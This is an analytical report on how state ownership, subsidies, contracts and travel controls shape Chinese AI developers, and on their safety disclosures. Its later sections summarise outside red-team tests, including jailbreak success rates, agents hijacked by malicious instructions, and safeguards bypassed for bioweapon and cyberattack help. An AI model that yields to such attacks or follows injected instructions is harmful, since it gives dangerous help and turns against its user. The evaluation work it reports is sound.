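In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) studied the 15 companies that the science ministry named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. Each company had an assigned field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Cheng and Lim collected ownership figures as of December 2024 from annual reports, company websites and government announcements. They also read procurement contracts and local policies, and interviewed a few people in the industry.

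State bodies owned an average of 6.17% of the 15 companies, ten of which had no state equity. The surveillance-camera maker Hikvision had the most, at 41.6%, and without it the average falls to about 3.6%. The other four with state equity were the facial-recognition company Yitu (23.72%), the insurer Ping An (13.43%), the speech-recognition company iFlytek (13.25%) and the security company Qihoo 360 (0.56%).

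A minority shareholder can take part in big decisions. The state-owned phone operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, and by 2021 it held about 12%. It can nominate a member of the board committee that advises on strategy, large investments and research priorities. It also promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At Ping An, a similar committee includes He Jianfeng, the chairman and party secretary of a Shenzhen state investment company that owns 5.29% of Ping An's shares. Ping An reports that it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions, but companies often make such statements, and this one doesn't show whether He Jianfeng ever asked for something the managers did not want.

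The state can get more influence for less money by holding a golden share. This is a small stake, often 1%, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. A fund controlled by the CAC has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, so the agency that decides whether their chatbots can launch may also have a say inside the companies. Cheng and Lim record zero state ownership for both because their figures mostly cover listed parent companies, so a zero in their data is weak evidence that officials have no say.

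Cheng and Lim think the government deliberately keeps its stakes low so that companies can move quickly and look independent to foreign regulators. They conclude that its approach is collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. The ownership figures are not enough to support that conclusion, since a government that can suspend an app can make a company comply without owning shares in it. The list of champions is also old and leaves out ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax, which now matter more to AI safety than most of the companies on it.

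### Subsidies and lenient enforcement

Cheng and Lim treat local subsidies as a form of regulation because officials use them to steer companies towards national goals. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research and for training AI models, and up to 100 million yuan each for using models and for applying AI in priority industries. Guizhou, a cool province with plenty of hydropower, attracts data centres with cheap electricity and land. Hangzhou's "AI Town", a cluster of AI companies, paid out 43 million yuan in 2019 for research, office costs and cloud services, according to ChinAI. These schemes reward companies for building and using AI, much as the AI Plus targets do.

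Local officials can also offer leniency. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law had settled who was liable for accidents. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city. One hit a pedestrian that year, which drew attention to the gaps in safety and insurance rules. In Shenzhen the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021 under vague local guidelines. The national aviation regulator did not formally approve the service until 2023.

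Baidu needed permits and Wuhan wanted an industry, so each depended on the other. These cases suggest that a city with an interest in a company's success will relax the rules for it. However, Cheng and Lim do not show that the taxis were more dangerous than human drivers, and trial zones can be a sensible way to learn about a new technology. Researchers have linked political connections to workplace deaths in older Chinese industries, where accident records make the harm easier to count.

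Companies try to stay on good terms with such officials. Cheng and Lim cite a study of 6,541 annual company records from 2007 to 2018, which found that firms spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed. The protection seems to come from a particular official, so a company may have to earn it again when a new one takes over.

### The state as customer

Government agencies buy a great deal of AI for policing and city management. Cheng and Lim found that the contracts they read strictly limit what companies can do with government data, although many researchers have assumed that companies can use it freely. Yitu, which supplied facial recognition to a railway police bureau, had to hand over the custom source code and documents without keeping copies, return the data and delete it from its own systems. A manager at a state-owned enterprise told Cheng and Lim that AI companies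 supply only the technology and the data stays in government databases. Cheng and Lim accept that companies may have informal arrangements that no published contract mentions.

Huawei's contract to run cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government includes financial penalties to enforce security. Huawei must pay 20% of the contract's value if it breaks the data-handling terms, and 30% if it fails to return and destroy the data when the contract ends. If it conceals a major security incident, it must refund everything it has received and pay a further 20%. On a contract worth 10 million yuan, a 30% penalty would be 3 million yuan, 15 times the largest fine in the companion AI rules. Officials could use similar terms in contracts with AI developers to require tests for dangerous capabilities.

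Buyers more often specify performance. In one tender, Shanghai's Songjiang district asked for a system that could process 96 video streams at once, compare 160 faces a second and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99% accuracy. A company competing for this contract would spend its research money on speed and accuracy.

Relying heavily on government customers can also push a company to seek other business. SenseTime's revenue fell by 10.6% in 2023 as its income from smart-city projects shrank and public bodies left bills unpaid. The company moved towards generative AI and systems for cars.

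### Police contracts and facial-recognition software

Cheng and Lim read a few contracts closely, while Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, used statistics to ask whether government data helps companies develop commercial products. The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 police and other public-security contracts involving at least one of these companies. They measured output by counting the software releases and major upgrades that each company registered with the industry ministry.

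A simple comparison of companies with and without contracts would mislead, because the police choose stronger companies. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at companies whose first government contract was with a public-security agency, and split them by location. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if they had bought fewer. They then compared how much each group's output rose after the contract. In outline, their model is:

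*software released so far = company effect + period effect + effect of time since the first contract + extra effect if the contract was data-rich + error*

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the period effect removes changes that affected the whole industry. The extra effect is the estimate of interest. Economists call this design triple differences because it compares companies before and after they receive a contract, companies that have a contract with those that have yet to receive one, and one kind of contract with the other.

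Three years after their contracts, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% on their earlier level. The standard error is 0.55, so the likely range is roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, which makes it more plausible that the contracts caused the difference.

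By the same estimates, even a data-scarce contract raised commercial output by about 5.8 products over three years. The money, reputation and connections that come with a contract may therefore matter more than the data. But this larger figure is less reliable because it isn't based on the comparison between two groups of police suppliers.

A follow-up study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that local police bought more facial recognition after protests and other unrest. In places that had already bought more of it, weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect. A company whose first contract came from the police in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, a rise of 48.6%, and about five of them were commercial. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

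These results seem to conflict with the strict contracts that Cheng and Lim read. Cheng and Lim argue that companies innovate because the government pays them to build customised products, not because they can reuse its data. That could explain much of the general effect of a contract, but it explains less well why output rose more in places with more cameras. Beraja and colleagues checked whether data-rich contracts involved different tasks or better connections, and concluded that these differences did not explain the result. However, they inferred access to data from the number of cameras and did not observe any transfer. A company might also return the videos but keep what its algorithms had learned from them.

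Neither study of police contracts measures how companies respond to safety rules. The data-rich comparison uses contracts that end in 2019, more than two years before China's first national rules on algorithms took effect. Facial-recognition companies needed videos of faces, and the police had many of them. Language models learn largely from public text, and their developers can sell to businesses and consumers around the world. The developer of Kimi K3 therefore needs police contracts much less than Yitu did.

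State demand changes what companies build, and this is the finding most likely to apply to safety. Companies with contracts for better surveillance produce more surveillance software, and often more commercial software. Contracts for better safety tests might have a similar effect, but these studies don't show that state contracts make companies careful.

### Local money and foreign capital

State investment has become harder to avoid. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, Ji Xing, a partner at the investment firm Lighthouse Capital, says that state-linked investors supplied 41% of the money in yuan venture funds in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. State-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai have become the leading investors in AI. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that government venture investment has grown rapidly since 2014 and has gradually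 outpaced private investment in growth.

Government venture capital funds choose different companies from the ones the police choose. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that these funds back companies with weaker records than private funds do, although these companies then grow faster. According to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University summary of that research, 71% of AI companies with both government and private investors received government money first. Private investors seem to treat government investment as a recommendation, so an official who withholds it may cost a start-up much more money than the government would have invested.

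According to ChinAI's summary of an article by the New York Times reporter Meaghan Tobin, founders in Hangzhou told her they could take government funding and adapt their product to the Chinese market, or raise enough money themselves to open an office somewhere like Singapore and look for foreign investors. For most, only government funding was realistic. A founder who takes it will probably care most about filing and local officials, while one who goes to Singapore also has to satisfy foreign investors and regulators.

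The state does not act as a single investor, however. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* describes how local leaders' career interests, the central government's ambitions and private investors' financial interests all shape the state's technology funds. It adds that the funds are hard to supervise because their investments are technical. A fund manager who struggles to judge whether a start-up's technology works is unlikely to notice that the start-up has skipped testing whether its model can help with cyberattacks.

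### Party branches and founders' political posts

The party's constitution calls for a branch in any company with at least three party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In state-owned enterprises the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private companies the party organisation has a weaker formal role. It is supposed to guide the company in following the law and party policy, organise members and work with the trade union.

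A company's party branch can tell managers what officials want before a rule exists, and it can report problems to the party. It is much less clear that the branch could stop a launch the founder wanted. Jeffrey Ding mocks commentators who think that having a party committee settles whether a Chinese company can resist the state. Alibaba had a party committee when it refused to share its customers' loan data.

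Many founders also hold political posts. Pony Ma of Tencent has been a member of the National People's Congress, the legislature, and Robin Li of Baidu has sat on the main political advisory body. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies which found that all but five founders or controlling owners had formal ties to the party-state. Ties this common can't explain why some of these companies obey a rule more readily than others. Founders also use their posts to ask for policies that would help their companies. In 2022 Li proposed policies to speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, a business in which Baidu had invested heavily.

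### Travel approvals for AI staff

Since 2026 the government has also restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that academics, public employees and executives of state-owned enterprises had faced similar controls for years, but that applying them to private AI companies was new. Beijing had taken a milder step in March 2025, when it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

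The controls tightened in September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported new rules that allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. Later that month, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The reports about company staff and their families rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the controls cover.

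The state can impose these controls without owning shares in a company or buying anything from it. They make it harder for a developer to threaten to move abroad, and they give officials personal leverage over the people who decide how to respond to a rule. A founder who needs permission to go on holiday has a reason to avoid arguing with a ministry on any subject.

The controls are officially meant to protect technology, though, and they could make safety work harder. Researchers who cannot travel freely will find it harder to compare methods with foreign colleagues or attend meetings on AI risk. The Business Times suggests that engineers with global ambitions may leave earlier, before they become important enough for the controls to apply. Chinese developers would then lose some of the people best able to recognise a dangerous model.

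### Does dependence produce obedience?

Some developers with no recorded state ownership have been very obedient. Alibaba and Tencent removed companion characters in the summer of 2026, even though the law still allowed them for adults. The companies' fear of losing a much larger app explains this at least as well as any financial tie to the state. The quick export registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are a poor test of dependence on the state, because registration was compulsory.

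When state money does change companies' behaviour, it may promote goals other than safety. Developmental state theory predicts that companies will serve the goals officials reward, and the local schemes mostly reward growth. A developer that receives a grant for training a large model has a reason to train it quickly. If a delay would embarrass local officials, they may even help the developer put off awkward questions, as Wuhan's treatment of Baidu suggests.

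Companies that receive state support also differ from other companies before they receive it. In the study of police contracts, companies that won any government contract had an average capitalisation of $22.8 million, against $5.1 million for those that won none, and were more than four years older. Older, richer companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff whether or not the state is a customer. Government venture funds tend to back younger, less wealthy companies, which may neglect safety because they are new and short of staff rather than because the state funds them.

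Subsidies create a further problem because many cities consider applications only from companies that have already filed. Suppose that 60 of a city's 100 developers would file even without grants and 40 would not, and that the city gives grants to 30 of the 60. All 30 companies with grants have filed, but only 30 of the other 70 (43%) have. A researcher would see a gap of 57 percentage points even though the grants had changed nobody's behaviour. In practice, some companies probably file because they want a grant, and that part of the gap would be a real effect of state money.

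Foreign customers and private investors complicate the comparison further. If a bank in Singapore asks MiniMax for test results, MiniMax may test more than a developer that sells only to Chinese city governments. But a company independent of the Chinese state is not necessarily more careful, because foreign customers may care mainly about price and data protection, and private investors can be as impatient for a launch as city officials.

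### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers would need to follow the same developers over several years, recording each one's grants, state shareholdings (including those in subsidiaries), public contracts and share of revenue from abroad. Companies listed in China or Hong Kong report government grants in their accounts, but most start-ups publish no accounts. To assess safety, researchers would record filing dates, penalties, the tests a developer ran before each release, any launch it delayed because of those tests, and the results of outside tests of the same model. They would need to score content safety and frontier safety separately, since state support could improve the first without improving the second.

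The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Content safety | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence produces obedience | Improves after state support begins | Improves after support begins, if officials ask for it |
| State money rewards growth | Changes little | Stays the same or gets worse as launches speed up |
| The state chooses compliant companies | Is already good before support begins | Does not change when support begins |
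| Foreign customers matter more | Meets CAC rules whatever the source of money | Improves as sales to demanding foreign customers rise |

A change in compliance after a grant would not be enough to show that the grant caused it, because a company may win a grant just as it is maturing and hiring a safety team. If cities released their scores, it would be better to compare companies that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. Researchers could also study what happens when local leaders change. If a developer's compliance improves after a friendly mayor leaves, the mayor had probably been protecting it from regulators, while if compliance gets worse, the mayor had probably been pressing it to follow the rules.

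Such a study is feasible for content safety, since China has thousands of filings from companies of every size. Frontier safety is much harder to study statistically because only a few Chinese developers train models powerful enough to raise frontier risks. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, could compare 387 companies with data-rich first contracts and 532 with data-scarce ones. For frontier developers, researchers would learn more from internal records of a few launches, including details of who asked for a test, who paid for it and who could have stopped the release.

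## What developers publish about safety and how their models behave in tests

Developers rarely show how they decided to launch a model, so most evidence about frontier safety at Chinese developers comes from the results they publish and from tests that outsiders run on their models. Much of this evidence suggests that companies do what regulators check and little more. The tests support that inference better than the published results do, and events since August 2026 have complicated it.

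### Published safety results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported how often nine leading Chinese developers publish safety results. The nine are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. According to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The news site Arab 48, in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), adds that 741 were product models and 116 research models.

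SemiAnalysis searched model cards (short documents that describe a model), release notes and technical reports. It counted a disclosure only if the document gave a specific result for a named model on harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). It did not count general statements that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety.

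| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Matched result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no matched result. The public could use 22 of the 31 models with results before it could read those results.

The percentages depend heavily on how many sizes of each model a company releases, because a result for a flagship did not count for its other sizes. A company that published a test result for its largest model and also released nine smaller versions would have a disclosure rate of 10%, while one that published the same result and released only the large model would have a rate of 100%. Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes, so the overall figure of 3.6% probably understates how often developers disclose results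 for their most important models. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the figures to rank companies.

This problem doesn't affect another of the firm's findings, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That includes ByteDance, despite its new safety department. Developers may still have published some tests, since thorough tests in only one of the three fields would not meet this standard.

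The report gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but a count of every small and experimental American model would also include many without one. The 3.6% figure is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, and the comparison of flagship models is much better evidence.

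A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Developers have to measure refusal rates for regulatory filing, and SemiAnalysis would have counted those rates if companies had published them. Developers evidently keep results private even in content safety, where the law requires testing, so they may also have unpublished results from frontier safety tests.

Companies describe their safety work in general terms. Mint reports that DeepSeek says that throughout development it runs safety assessments and red-team tests, in which staff attack their own model to find weaknesses. DeepSeek advises restricting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for important actions. Alibaba and Tencent have published similar principles. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether a particular model passed any tests.

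DeepSeek has also published at least one unflattering result. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's technical papers show jailbreaks succeeding on its models up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project then tested DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and got past the safeguards easily.

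### The 2024 commitments and the safety index

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, endorsed safety commitments that could have changed these habits. An industry alliance with official backing drew up the commitments. The companies promised in general terms to organise safety teams, test their models and be more open about how they manage risks, but no regulator enforces these promises. Some months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation to drive growth, so companies risked little by not keeping their promises.

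The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* points out that DeepSeek documented no safety tests before it released the weights of its V3.2 model, about a year after the commitments. It adds that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, meaning a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. SemiAnalysis's totals don't show whether the commitments helped, because they combine releases from before and after December 2024.

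The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the most detailed grades. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, and asked seven experts to grade each company from A to F. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the three Chinese companies beside three American ones.

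| Domain | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | C- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | D+ | F |
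| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D+ | D |

Z.AI and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a domain that includes benchmarks of harmful output, watermarking and user privacy, which Chinese rules also cover. The two Chinese companies failed risk assessment, where the experts looked for dangerous-capability tests and independent reviews that no binding Chinese rule requires. We would expect this pattern if regulation determined what companies work on. The Future of Life Institute also attributes the two companies' ratings largely to the regulatory environment and not to any safety leadership of their own. In the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires, such as content labelling and incident reporting.

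The index and SemiAnalysis's count both reward companies for publishing, so they are not independent. The experts also had less information about Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not return the institute's survey, than about Z.AI, which did. DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.AI from D to D- between the two editions, but a shift of one grade could easily come from new indicators or a change in the panel's mood. The French developer Mistral received the lowest score despite the European Union's AI law, so strict regulation at home does not reliably produce a good grade.

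### Political answers

The CAC checks political output before a service launches, so an audit of political answers tests something developers have to get right. An early audit, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (Yu, ChinaTalk, 2024), compared four Chinese chatbots' answers to political questions on their regulated Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site where developers censor less. The regulated versions gave a narrower range of answers but still handled open-ended questions reasonably well. Because Yu compared the same companies' products under stricter and looser control, regulation explains the gap better than a company's own political views.

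The American government also runs such audits through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, much the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It matched only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

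The gap between models' answers in Chinese and in other languages fits developers that care mainly about the regulator, since they would put most of their effort into Chinese. Training data may also be a simpler cause. Censors have shaped Chinese-language websites for decades, so a model trained on them will pick up official phrasing without extra work by the developer.

Political training also affects answers about places where Chinese censors have no obvious interest. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the country in question altogether. The rate varied with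 language and was lower in English, where 24% of answers contained significant party framing. No known check requires models to go this far. They probably do so more because of blunt training than political zeal, since it is easier to make a model cautious about a whole topic than to teach it which countries matter to the CAC.

Researchers disagree about how hard this training is to undo. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model distilled from a DeepSeek model, meaning that it was trained on the DeepSeek model's output. The DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the distilled model acknowledged the evidence. Both findings could be correct,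 because adapting an existing model keeps most of what it has learned, while distillation can fail to transfer some of it.

A chatbot service can block keywords before or after the model answers, and these filters are not included in the downloaded weights. An audit that tests only the weights will therefore understate how much censorship Chinese users encounter. For this reason, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) study the services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They describe compliance with the censorship standards as a complex challenge for the services.

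### Dangerous requests

Tests of dangerous requests give very different results depending on how hard the tester tries to get around a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, an American safety research group, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they set out to defeat its safeguards. FAR.AI had found the same contrast in May in its *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model refused every direct request, but attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. DeepSeek had also not fixed a publicly known weakness from its previous model.

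CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek supports the same conclusion. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their user's task. FAR.AI found similar weaknesses in later models, and DeepSeek's own papers report a high jailbreak rate. This additional evidence matters because readers might reasonably discount CAISI's announcement, which is openly political. In it, the commerce secretary calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

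Z.AI did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used three main tests of the model's safeguards and security:

- Malicious cyber requests: testers submitted 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times.
- Building working attacks: on ten longer tasks, each with up to 300 steps and no openly malicious wording, the model never refused to develop an attack on vulnerable software.
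- Hijacking: none of 31 published attacks diverted an agent from its task. Attacks that CAISI tailored to the model worked less well than on other open-weight models but better than on closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but many more than the American models did. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. Z.AI had published no results of its own for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

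These comparisons put Chinese models at some disadvantage. CAISI downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models as their makers offer them, with extra filters switched on. Z.AI's own service might have stronger protections. But an attacker would choose the downloaded version, so the setup is realistic for judging misuse.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber tasks. On a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.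 Real companies would be harder targets, because the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

Chinese institutions also test models, but they identify fewer of them by name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. CAICT anonymised most results, so customers cannot use them to avoid the worst models, and the developers of those models suffer little embarrassment. Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks in July 2026, under a headline that said several models had crossed a key threshold.

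### Comparing the two kinds of test

The apparent contrast in these results between strict political control and weak protection against danger depends on how the models were tested. The political audits mostly use plain questions, while the alarming figures on dangerous requests come from deliberate attacks. On plain questions, the contrast disappears or reverses. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help in 0.3% of cases when asked plainly, whereas about two-thirds of Kimi's answers in the CEIAS audit contained no party messaging.

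Those two numbers are not equivalent either. A bland answer can satisfy the CAC without reciting any official position, and CEIAS's questions were about other countries. A fair comparison would put political and dangerous questions to one model, in one language and through one service, both plainly and under attack. If the political safeguards also failed under attack, developers would be neglecting resistance to attacks in general, not just protection against dangerous requests.

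The filing test may explain much of the pattern. It uses plain questions, so a model that refuses 99.7% of plain requests would clear the test's 95% threshold even if a determined attacker could get almost anything out of it. Regulators also read political answers more carefully, and a single bad one can lead to a company losing its app. A developer preparing for the test therefore has good reason to work on ordinary refusals and much less reason to spend months defending against attackers.

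### Moonshot's review and the cuts in cyber capability

In July 2026 the British security company Mindgard defeated the safeguards of two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mindgard had not established whether the dangerous information the models gave would work. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Moonshot told the BBC it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. The Israeli news site Ynet reports in *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* that Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for publishing them. Mindgard's founder replied that Moonshot had known since 27 July and that the published account left out the key details.

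Moonshot had planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 by that day, so the warning came too late to affect the launch much. The company said it welcomed outside testing, which the law did not require it to do. But an internal review with no published result is hard to credit, and FAR.AI's November results for K3.1 Pro suggest that the basic weakness remained.

On 24 October, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing the data suits an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, but would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. It also means that FAR.AI's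 figure somewhat overstates the cyber danger, since a model can agree to help with an attack and then do it badly.

Other developers took similar steps. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Luz Ding and Mark Anderson, Bloomberg) reports that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba also cut offensive abilities and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Axios' *A chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

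No binding rule required any of this, which counts against the claim that developers do only what regulators check, but the timing weakens that evidence. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba acted after the October draft of the export controls, which included a ban on certain malicious-code tools. Z.AI acted two months before the draft, but officials were already working on it, so the company may have known it was coming.

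Moonshot's choice of subject is better evidence of regulatory influence. Its announcement was about cyber data, and the draft gives most prominence to cyber risks. FAR.AI found that the model would also help with chemical and biological requests when its safeguards were attacked, but Chinese officials have paid less attention to those dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says a government white paper appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, although other state bodies had mentioned biological and nuclear risks. But cyberattacks are also the more immediate threat, so a careful developer might have started with cyber data even without a regulator. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

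### Other explanations

Developers have less reason to test weaker models for dangerous capabilities. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, and a model that can barely attack a network may not need an elaborate safety report. This explains fairly well why developers tested little in earlier years, and also why they took more precautions in the second half of 2026, as Chinese models became more capable. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would make real harm possible.

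That argument is less convincing for recent flagship models. CAISI judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had roughly the same cyber capabilities as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Anthropic published dangerous-capability results when it launched Opus 4.6, but Z.AI published none for GLM-5.2. A developer that is some months behind can also copy its rivals' test designs, which makes testing cheaper.

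A determined user can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so its developer might sensibly decide that jailbreak resistance is not worth much effort. But openness does not explain why GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. One of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss, also had open weights, although the average of 8% doesn't show how it did alone. Because nobody can recall open weights after release, developers also have a reason to do more testing for dangerous capabilities beforehand.

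Money matters more for the start-ups. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* notes that Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Z.AI are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise funds. Such a company could lose its next round of investment if it spent an extra month on tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model and spend part of that time on testing, while Z.AI usually takes days. A two-week delay was therefore a real sacrifice by Z.AI's standards.

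Budgets do not appear to be the main cause, though. The safety index gave Alibaba and Z.AI almost identical scores, even though Alibaba has far more money than Z.AI, whose 2025 revenue was only $105 million. xAI failed despite having raised enormous sums. A small budget can explain why a company skips an expensive biological test, but not why it withholds a refusal rate it has already measured for a regulatory filing.

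Disclosure to officials better explains the gaps SemiAnalysis found in what developers publish. The rules on generative AI and deep synthesis require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state but not to the public. The CAC may therefore know a great deal that SemiAnalysis could not find. However, reporting to officials cannot explain FAR.AI's results, because a 98% success rate for attacks on a model does not depend on what its developer has told the government. It also explains little about the missing frontier tests, since no binding rule requires companies to send such results to anyone.

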